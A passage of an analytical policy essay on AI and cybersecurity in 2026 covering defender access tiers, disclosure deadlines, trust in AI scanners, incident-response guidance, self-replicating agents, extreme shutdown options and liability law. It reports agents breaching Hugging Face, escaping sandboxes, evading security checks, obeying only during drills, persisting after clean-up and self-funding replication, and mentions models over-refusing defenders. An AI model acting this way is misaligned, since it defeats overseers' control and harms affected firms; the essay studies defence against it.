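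Garrity calls this a "staggering failure", which seems too strong because many of the findings are unconfirmed candidates that maintainers could not have been expected to fix. The record is probably also incomplete, since Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number marked as fixed. But incomplete records cannot easily explain why findings grew by 45% in eight weeks while fixes grew by 7%. Jeff Williams, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*, had warned in June that "most organizations still remediate at human speed".

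Anthropic seems to agree with much of this. When it launched a wider programme called the Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. In August it had announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Funding maintainers is a sensible use of that money, since they are the ones who have fallen behind.

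Another part of the Cyber Mission could make the problem worse. OSS Scanner sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up, with no human review (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. That is a lot of checking for six minor vulnerabilities, though curl is only one project and some of the rejected reports may still have described ordinary bugs.

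### What attackers did with the same abilities

How much these defences protect people depends on what attackers can do, and warnings about that are easier to find than measurements. In August, OpenAI announced an expansion of Daybreak, its programme for defenders, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. It predicted that attackers would increasingly use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, in some cases without human direction. Anthropic wrote in October that state-sponsored groups had spent years gaining footholds in critical infrastructure, but most of those intrusions began before models could do this work.

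By early November, VulnCheck knew of real-world attacks that used two of the 442 flaws it had traced to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Garrity concludes that the danger from such flaws looks exaggerated. But people may have fixed some of them before attackers could use them, which is the purpose of the project. The count includes only published flaws that Anthropic found, so it would miss an attacker who used AI to find a different one. It also does not show whether the attackers in those two cases used AI.

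The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence of what AI can do, but it came out of a test with safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence of how much ordinary criminals gained from AI in the autumn of 2026. Defenders can reasonably prepare for such attacks even if they are not yet common.

### Who gets access first

Anthropic had only 50 places at first, so it concentrated on organisations whose software many others use. Firms without access to Mythos can still benefit. The timber merchant gains from a repair to the program that reads its order files, as long as the program's maintainer has access and the merchant's contractor installs the new version. The approach does less for software that only one firm uses. If the contractor wrote part of the merchant's site himself, no Glasswing partner will ever scan that part.

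In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, health care and communications, sectors that had been poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times the number that had them.

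In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. The company tested the safeguards at each level with Claude Opus 5.5, giving the model 50 attempts at multi-stage cyber operations. The table is based on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Who can qualify | Work it adds | Result of 50 attempts |
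|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Anyone | Code review, finding flaws in one's own code | All blocked at the start |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 blocked, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
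| Specialized | A small group of verified organisations | Tests of power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and similar | – |

The results suggest that the levels differ, though the four successes at the Defense level show that a dishonest applicant could get something useful from it. The merchant's contractor could check his own code without approval, and a hospital's security team could probably get Defense access within days. An independent researcher cannot get Red Team access, however skilled. All three levels normally require customers to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, which some defenders may not be able to accept.

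Anthropic reviews each applicant for the Specialized level together with the US government. That is understandable for tests on power grids, but it gives one government a say over how well other countries can test their own grids. Anthropic says the same government has also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign grid operator that builds its defences around a single American model therefore takes on political as well as technical risk.

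OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue for most defenders and Red for more sensitive work. In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted users, after many defenders complained that leading models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Such refusals hampered Hugging Face's investigation in July.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave full access to the model's cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies in its trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. A later table from OpenAI shows that Blue users get fewer refusals on older models, but generally face the standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also has Red approval. Most defenders therefore work about one generation behind the best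 model, which still puts them ahead of attackers if attackers are two generations behind.

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish a list of the organisations it chose, because attackers could use it to pick targets. But without the list, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI chose the organisations that most needed help or the ones most likely to become large customers. Fortune describes defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream for the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety rules govern how capable a model is, not who may use it, so they don't settle the question either.

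DARPA took the opposite approach and released four of its seven finalists' systems immediately, with the others to follow within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Nobody had to apply, so both volunteer maintainers and criminals in any country could use them. Open release makes most sense for tools that are better at repairing software than attacking it, or that attackers could easily build themselves, and would be hard to justify for a model as capable as Astra.

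### How long the lead lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. This period is the adaptation buffer described in the previous section, and early access lets defenders use it for repairs as well as planning. Glasswing began in April, so its partners had perhaps eight to fourteen months in total.

The lead on any individual flaw seems to be shorter. On 17 November Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it published a serious flaw, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Anthropic's reason was that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw it keeps secret may not stay secret for long. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this. The number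 of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November, although some of the increase may come from a change in how Anthropic keeps its records.

Publishing a flaw warns users but also helps attackers find it. A shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers work faster or if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Otherwise, it leaves less time for a repair before publication, which lowers c. Anthropic already had serious reports that were past the 90-day deadline and still undisclosed, so some projects will miss a 30-day deadline. Anthropic tries to soften the effect of the shorter deadline by attaching a suggested patch where possible, agreeing on a workable pace with maintainers before sending large batches, and allowing more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

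A hospital that takes 491 days to install a patch cannot meet either deadline. Measures that don't depend on a particular patch protect it better, such as two-factor authentication and full logs, both of which Anthropic recommends in its May update. Software that updates itself, as most browsers do, would help even more, but a hospital may reasonably hesitate to allow automatic updates on devices such as infusion pumps.

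Like the adaptation buffer, early access gives no lead against an agent in its own developer's laboratory. Earlier models must have found the flaws the agent might use, and someone must have installed the repairs. This is another reason to put effort into c, because repairs remain in place when a new model arrives.

Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage by catching flaws before release and rewriting old programs in safer languages. This is plausible for companies like Mozilla, which control both the code and the updates, but much less plausible for a merchant's homemade ordering page.

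### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

These defences rely on AI systems to protect people from AI systems, which critics can fairly call circular. Some of the models involved have already misbehaved. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and trained the new model to refuse fewer risky requests. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its scanning product three weeks after disclosing that the model had published a malicious package during a test. A misaligned scanner could conceal a flaw, write a patch that introduces a new one, or attack the network it runs on.

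Proponents can reply that defenders do not need to trust a model whose work they can check. If a scanner reports a flaw in the program that reads order files, the maintainer can ask for a demonstration and run it on a test copy. Whether the demonstration opens the records does not depend on the model's motives. After applying the patch, the maintainer repeats the demonstration and confirms that ordinary orders still go through. Such a narrow task also needs little access. The scanner can work on a copy of the code with no internet connection, so even a badly misaligned scanner would have few ways to do harm, as long as the isolation holds.

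This is a good reply for individual findings, and Anthropic's May figures support it. Reviewers assessed 1,752 suspected serious flaws and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were serious. Severity is a matter of judgement that a demonstration alone cannot settle, so maintainers who let the model decide what to repair first may be trusting its judgement more than they realise.

A demonstration can confirm a flaw that a scanning model reports, but it can't reveal flaws that the model leaves out. Defenders can plant flaws, as DARPA did, and count how many the model misses, but a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and hide others. A second model from another developer would be a better check, unless both miss the same flaws. Patches are also hard to check. Tests can show that a patch blocks one attack and that the program still works, but they can't rule out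 a new flaw that nobody thought to test for.

Checks also protect people only if somebody has time to carry them out. Confirming one report is easy, but open-source software has a backlog of thousands. A model could help by reviewing the reports and patches too, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But if the same model finds a flaw, repairs it and approves the repair, the defender is again relying on the model, and a single defect in it could affect all three steps.

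Better models may reduce the problem. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, finds more flaws than earlier versions and is less prone to escape from its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). These are Anthropic's own results from controlled tests.

The reply fails almost completely once the defending system has to act on a live network. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system respond to intrusions at night. To be useful, the system needs the power to close accounts and disconnect machines within minutes, before anyone can check whether it is right. A mistaken or misaligned response could cut a ward off from its patient records, and logging the decision would not prevent that harm. The hospital could restrict the system to steps that a person can quickly reverse, such as suspending one login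 for an hour. The system would then stop some intruders more slowly, but a bad decision would block only one account for an hour.

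## Stopping an agent that has left its operator's control

Suspending one login for an hour stops an agent only if it has no other way to continue. It may have several logins, or have left a program on someone else's server. In the worst case that researchers discuss, it rents its own computers. Each of these situations changes who is able and allowed to stop the agent.

| Situation | Who can act | With what authority | Main difficulty |
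|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can still end the run | The operator or its host | Control of the account and machines | Somebody has to notice, and the stop has to remove the agent's access |
| The agent acts through other people's accounts or machines | Each owner, the firms that provide the accounts, the police | Ownership, terms of service, court orders | No single party can see or close every route |
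| The agent pays for and maintains its own computing | Computing providers, payment firms, network operators, governments | Contracts, financial-crime law, court orders, emergency powers | There is no operator to call, and one surviving copy may be enough to start again |

A single incident can pass through all three. Suppose the furniture maker learns on Monday what its plywood agent did. If the agent is still running on the firm's account, the firm can end the run. If the agent has also left a program on the timber merchant's server, ending the run does not remove it. The furniture maker may know exactly where the program is, but the merchant has to delete it, since the furniture maker has no right to do so and would be committing a second intrusion. If the agent has also rented a server elsewhere and installed a copy of itself there, neither firm has any power over the copy.

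Sometimes the owner of an affected machine does nothing. In April 2021 a US court let the FBI remove malicious programs from hundreds of private email servers whose owners had not removed them. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the attackers in, so the owners still had to do that themselves. A similar order could help against an agent, but one country's court cannot authorise a clean-up everywhere.

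### Checking that a stop works

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. The drill has to include agents working as a team.

An order to stop is text that the model might not obey, so a reliable stop has to cut the agent's access at the harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Cancelling a password, for example, works whether or not the agent cooperates. In a drill, checking that access was cut is also more useful than checking that the model obeyed, because a model that recognises the drill might obey only while it lasts.

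### The guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instructions. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. A recent executive order told US agencies to replace the older term with the new one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

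| Stage | Practice | An example of what it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Let agents reach only approved network addresses |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the harness, the machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs |
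| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs, including actions that the system refused |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected run automatically and pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checks before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
| Report | 9. Government | Report near-misses as well as what the law requires |
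| Report | 10. The public | Publish details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The guidance applies to a "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed, and the examples include unauthorised payments and messages as well as hacking. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which came before the breach of Hugging Face, shows why near-misses should be reported separately.

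The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the shutdown rules should also cover cases in which a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. If a developer stopped its agents only when a monitor raised an alarm, they would keep running after the monitor broke, when the developer knows least about them.

### The response, step by step

The practices are easiest to judge when applied to the plywood agent. On Monday morning the merchant notices that the furniture maker's account was used over the weekend to open a customer's private terms, and calls the furniture maker.

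The furniture maker has to confirm whether its agent did this and whether the agent is still running. It cannot rely on the agent's own report, which described a successful order. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance is to verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR had to do without outside models in July, when it used one of the models involved to read transcripts. Pausing a purchasing agent for an hour does almost no harm, so the firm should pause it before investigating. Pausing an agent that a hospital ward relies on is a much harder decision.

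**Revoking credentials.** Ending the run may leave valid tokens, which are digital passes that keep an account open without a new login. The furniture maker should cancel the agent's passwords and tokens, including any the agent could have read but was never given. The furniture maker can do this only for its own accounts, so the merchant has to cancel the furniture maker's access to the ordering site and any staff login the agent may have seen.

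Responders disconnect an affected machine from the network but usually leave it switched on, because some evidence exists only in its working memory. They also have to remove whatever the agent left behind, which may take more than one round. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents re-created their message board by another method after the first clean-up. Responders who do not know which agents are involved may shut down far too much. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that existing response methods do not deal well with systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe, and that this could lead responders to suspend whole systems excessively. Records that show which agents are involved help a firm keep the others working.

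Wiping a machine makes it safer but destroys the record of what happened, so responders need to copy that evidence first. The guidance calls for developers to keep model weights and the agent's written reasoning as well as ordinary logs. The furniture maker probably has neither the weights nor the reasoning, and would have to ask its host or the developer to save them before they are routinely deleted.

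**Warning affected parties.** The merchant needs to know which files the agent opened, and the larger customer needs to know that somebody saw its terms. Any firm whose systems the agent used also needs a warning, even if it was not the target. An early warning will contain mistakes, but it lets the merchant start changing its passwords.

To restore the agent, the firm rebuilds its setup from a copy it knows is clean and checks that the shutdown mechanism works. It then replays the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Somebody in charge must decide whether to restart the agent and record the remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, penalising the model each time a monitor catches it may teach it to avoid the monitor instead of the misconduct. Under the guidance, recovery should therefore neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

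People may be too slow to carry out the early steps. Some participants at a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A firm could automate pausing the agent and cancelling its tokens, since it can reverse both if the alarm was false. A person should decide whether to delete data or notify customers.

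### Guidance for laboratories, or for their victims

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the agencies wrote their guidance for the wrong readers. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The co-founder has a commercial interest in telling companies they lack protection, but the guidance does name organisations that train or evaluate agents as its main audience, and adds only that it "may also apply to deployers".

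He also objects that the guidance does not include identity among the layers it tells developers to monitor, meaning the accounts, permissions and tokens an agent uses to act on other firms' systems. The merchant has its own record of each login, which would help if the furniture maker's logs were missing or false.

These records may not last long enough, because many companies delete logs after about 90 days. The Australian government heard about the incident involving its Medicare portal after 84 days, which would leave a company with a 90-day policy six days to save the first entries. TechRadar notes that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, and by then a 90-day log would have lost the first month. Keeping login records for a year costs little compared with most of the measures in the guidance.

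His complaint about the definition is weaker. The agencies count an action as instructed even when the instruction was hidden and came from an attacker, so a hijacked agent is not a control incident. That makes sense for a developer that wants to know what to fix, but the merchant has to cancel the same passwords whether the agent was hijacked or acted without instruction.

The guidance asks developers to notify victims, share transcripts with them and give them a way to report, so the charge that it ignores victims is also too strong. Organisations that use agents have had separate advice since 1 May, when CISA (2026) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, it advises them to plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and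 risk containment over efficiency gains".

But neither document is written mainly for a timber merchant that doesn't train or run agents. The merchant can treat the incident as an intrusion and follow ordinary advice. That advice doesn't include a way to find the agent's operator and obtain the agent's records, and a voluntary practice gives the merchant no right to those records. NIST plans to revise its general incident guidance and may add a part on unintended actions that cause harm, which would be a good place to fill this gap.

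### Agents that pay for their own computing

All of these steps assume that somebody owns the account or machine the agent runs on. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered what might happen if nobody did. In its scenario, agents earn money, use it to buy computing power and run more copies of themselves until there are too many to shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated, for example, that agents with 5% of the market in fraudulent business emails would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But that estimate reflects the size of the market and isn't evidence that agents could take that share from the criminals who already have it.

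Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, revived the idea in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) after the summer's incidents. He calls the agents in those incidents "persistent", because they broke out of their limits while pursuing a task. A "sovereign" agent would seek its own survival indefinitely. It could obtain computing power, copy itself across networks and resist attempts to stop it. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* lists three ways Hayum thinks one could arise. Somebody might tell an agent to survive, somebody might give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent might conclude that surviving is the best way to do its job.

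Someone may well tell an agent to survive, which would be misuse rather than misalignment. The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, claimed to have built an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without people. Hayum thinks agents were limited at that time but have improved considerably since.

It is hard to judge how close agents are to being able to replicate themselves. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which separately tests the abilities that self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing and copying a model's weights. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in nine groups. Models could rent computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up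 copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so those scores are best read as a minimum. The agents in the July incidents showed persistence and coordination, but OpenAI was paying for their computing, and investigators found no sign that they had made full copies of themselves. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself for months, which would also require routine work such as finding customers and paying bills on time.

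A simple model shows what the agents would need. Suppose each copy earns r dollars an hour and spends c on computing. It runs for T hours on average before somebody shuts it down, and starting a replacement costs K. The number of replacements that each copy can fund is

R = (r − c) × T / K

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If a copy earns $3 an hour, spends $2, lasts 30 days and costs $200 to replace, R is 3.6. These figures are invented, but three different changes would each bring R below 1:

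| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Providers find each copy within a week | 0.84 |
| Identity checks raise the cost of a replacement to $1,000 | 0.72 |
| Payment firms cut earnings to $2.20 an hour | 0.72 |

Defenders can find the copies gradually, as long as they keep R below 1 until none are left. But if the agents steal their computing power, so that c is zero, and everything else is as before, R is still about 2.5 even when defenders find each copy within a week. The calculation also assumes that defenders find copies independently of one another. In practice, a few copies may be much better hidden than the rest, and the population could recover from those.

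### What each firm could cut off

An agent is easiest to stop when it rents both its machines and access to its model. If it sends each request to a developer's commercial service, the developer can cut off its access to the model by closing the account. An agent with its own copy of the weights does not depend on the developer, so the October guidance tells developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. Agents that run on open-weight models are harder to stop for the same reason.

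Computing providers can suspend the account an agent is using, stop its machines and keep a copy for investigators. Their terms of service usually allow this when a customer breaks the rules, so they don't need to wait for a court order. They can act only on their own machines, and an agent may move to a smaller provider that checks its customers less carefully. If the agent is using a stolen account, suspending it also shuts down the innocent customer's business.

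Payment firms can refuse transfers and freeze balances. Banks already have to know their customers and report suspicious transactions, so much of the legal authority exists. An agent can only partly avoid these controls by using cryptocurrency. Exchanges can freeze coins they hold for customers. Nobody can freeze bitcoin that an agent holds itself, though the agent still needs someone to accept it as payment. Payment firms have the most influence over agents that barely cover their costs. In the example above, cutting earnings by a third would leave nothing for replacements, but losing a dollar an hour would make little difference to an agent that earned $30 an hour.

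Network operators can disconnect a server, and the companies that register web addresses can suspend them. A disconnected agent may keep running, but it cannot earn money, give orders to other copies or harm anyone at a distance. Network operators cannot read most traffic because it is encrypted, so they depend on others to tell them what to block. Unrelated sites often share an IP address, and blocking it would take them all offline.

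If these firms act one at a time, the agent can replace what it has lost before the next firm acts. They need to agree beforehand on who can call for joint action and what evidence they will accept. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, Hayum proposes a joint government and business group, and new laws on identity checks, cybersecurity and payments. He also wants the United States to lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models. Such limits would make self-sustaining agents rarer, but they would also take away the kind of model Hugging Face used to investigate its breach.

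Joint action would sometimes cut off the wrong agent, because some people will run agents that legitimately earn money and pay their own bills, and from outside these may look much like an agent with no owner. A firm that lost its computing, bank account and web address at once could be out of business within a week, so an owner should be able to come forward and get these back quickly. An agent without an owner could not easily do the same, so the appeal would also help to distinguish the two.

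### Options of last resort

If all of this failed, governments might consider measures that affect the whole world. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, examined three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) and doubted that any would be reliable.

One option is to release a specialised AI system to fight the rogue one, either by hunting down its copies or by occupying the computing resources they need. This would be the least destructive of the three options if it worked. But the defending system would have to run on millions of machines without their owners' permission, and could damage them. It would also have to be as capable as its target, and if humans lost control of it too, there could be two rogue systems.

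Governments could instead try to shut down the internet. This would stop copies of the agent from coordinating, spreading or earning money, but it would also halt card payments, deliveries and much of health care within hours. The people responding to the emergency would lose their main means of communication. A shutdown would be hard to carry out, because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and governments that may not agree there is an emergency would have to cooperate. Any copies still running when connections were restored could carry on.

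The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a very large area, though it would take many to affect the whole Earth. Many people would die from the loss of electricity, clean water and hospitals, and another nuclear power might mistake an explosion for the start of a war. Even with many explosions, the effect on any particular data centre is uncertain, and protected machines and stored copies of the agent might survive.

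All three have the same timing problem. While an agent has few copies, ordinary measures may still work, and no government could justify this much damage. By the time the danger is obvious, the copies may be widespread, which is when the extreme measures are least likely to succeed. An agent that nobody can stop may also be doing only limited harm, such as fraud, which would not justify cutting off the world's electricity.

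Smaller versions of these measures are more realistic. A few companies own a large share of the world's most powerful data centres, and governments could ask them to pause some kinds of work for a day while investigators search for copies. A pause would be expensive but reversible, and governments could rehearse it with the companies, which would hardly be possible with a nuclear explosion. It would also require deciding in advance who can request it and on what evidence. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, argues that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risk from an AI system that human oversight fails to constrain.

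## Liability, reporting duties and audits

The October guidance recommends that developers tell victims about an incident, but this is voluntary, so the timber merchant cannot enforce it. Law can give the merchant enforceable rights and change how companies behave without prescribing how they train a model. Liability makes companies pay for harm to outsiders, and reporting duties help other people protect themselves. Audits test companies' claims about their precautions, and insurers price the remaining risk.

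### One intrusion under two liability rules

Suppose a developer tests how well an agent can hack and isolates the test the way most of the industry does. The agent gets out anyway and enters a timber merchant's system. Investigators, repairs and lost orders cost the merchant £1 million.

Under a negligence rule, the merchant has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer will reply that it followed industry custom. Custom is good evidence of reasonable care, but US courts do not treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable after a storm sank the barges they were towing. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other tug owners supplied them either. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. In a 1947 case he gave a test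 for when leaving out a precaution is negligent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose stronger isolation costs £50,000 per test and cuts the chance of this intrusion from 10% to 2%. It prevents £80,000 of expected harm, which is more than the isolation costs, so a court that used Hand's test would make the developer pay, while one that deferred to custom would leave the merchant to bear the loss.

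Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its agent causes, even if the developer was careful. The merchant still has to show whose agent caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory.

| | Negligence, if the court accepts custom | Negligence, if the court uses Hand's test | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays after customary isolation | Merchant | Developer | Developer |
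| Who pays after stronger isolation | Merchant | Merchant | Developer |
| What the rule encourages | Doing what competitors do | Buying precautions that a court would think worthwhile | Buying worthwhile precautions, and dropping tests that do not justify the remaining risk |

Even with stronger isolation, £20,000 of expected harm remains. A careful developer who is liable only for negligence will ignore that harm and run any test worth more than £50,000 to it. Under strict liability, the test must be worth more than £70,000. Strict liability can deter too many tests, because a test may also benefit the public by revealing a danger before release. If a test is worth £60,000 to the developer and £30,000 to everyone else, strict liability might stop a test that society should want. But it would be fairer for a government to subsidise such tests than to leave the loss with whichever merchant's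 systems an agent happens to enter.

Strict liability seems the better rule here, since the developer chose to run the test and has nearly all the evidence. It might make merchants less careful, though courts could award less to a merchant who left its records unlocked. Many courts restrict claims for purely financial losses, so the merchant might recover little under either rule.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has come close to endorsing strict liability for damage caused by agents during tests. He suggested that if a developer gives agents a cybersecurity test and they end up hacking someone, the developer should be responsible for the damage, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

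Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds the model and another runs the agent. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable proposes holding the business responsible for the access it gives an agent. The developer would be responsible when limits it promised fail because of a defect in the model. For example, a furniture maker would pay if it had given its purchasing agent far more access than it needed. It could recover the cost from the developer if the developer had guaranteed that the agent would respect a refusal.

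### Losses larger than the company

Liability works poorly for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with £10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing £500 billion of damage. The expected harm is £500 million, but the developer's expected loss is only £10 million. Even under strict liability, it would expect to save money by skipping a £50 million precaution that removed the risk.

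Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect how well a developer isolates its agents, and to charge more if the isolation is weak. Montel thinks developers would have to build in firm limits and monitoring if insurers refused to cover companies whose agents lack them. His employer sells security products and could benefit from this, but building insurers have long influenced fire precautions in a similar way.

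Insurers would struggle to price liability cover for AI agents. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. An insurer who relied on the database would badly underestimate how often agents misbehave. Claims may also arrive together, because a flaw in one model can affect thousands of firms at once. Insurers usually cap what they will pay for such correlated failures, which leaves the largest losses uncovered.

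The US nuclear industry has a partial solution. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that cover, all operators must contribute to a shared pool. A similar pool for AI developers would give each one a reason to care whether its competitors take precautions. But US law also caps the total that nuclear operators pay, so the public still bears the risk of losses above the cap. For losses that large, duties that apply before any harm occurs matter more than compensation.

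### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

Most of the new American duties had not taken effect by December 2026. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to tell the victim of an intrusion that it happened.

| Law | Main duty | When it applies | Harm during testing | Duty to tell victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the authorities | Since August 2025 | Mostly excluded before release | No |
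| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for expert auditors | Criteria due by January 2028 | No reporting duty | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register and meet independence rules | From January 2029 | No reporting duty | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large ones hire auditors | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Included, above a high threshold | No |
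| New York RAISE Act | Developers report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Included, above a high threshold | No |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers covered by Article 55 must report such incidents without undue delay. But the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the duty might have covered only the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it takes effect, a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply only to systems already on the market.

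The Illinois and New York laws cover models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, whether or not the developer has released them. The engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It can be any of these:

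- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The catastrophic-risk definition includes harm from development as well as deployment, so it covers testing. But the breach of Hugging Face might not have qualified. Nobody has reported injuries or damage near $1 billion, which leaves only the deception category. That category excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but the July test was designed to measure hacking. An official could argue that the breach qualified because the agents often reasoned about how to avoid automatic security checks. OpenAI could reply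 that the agents were not deceiving the developer, or that their behavior did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into one timber merchant's records would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

Even a qualifying report might not reach the merchant. Under the RAISE Act's reporting section (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), developers report to a state office, which may pass the information to other government bodies. The public has no right to see individual reports, and the office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. Illinois has similar rules. Confidentiality may make developers more candid and keep useful details from other attackers, but neither benefit justifies withholding the report from the company whose system the agent entered.

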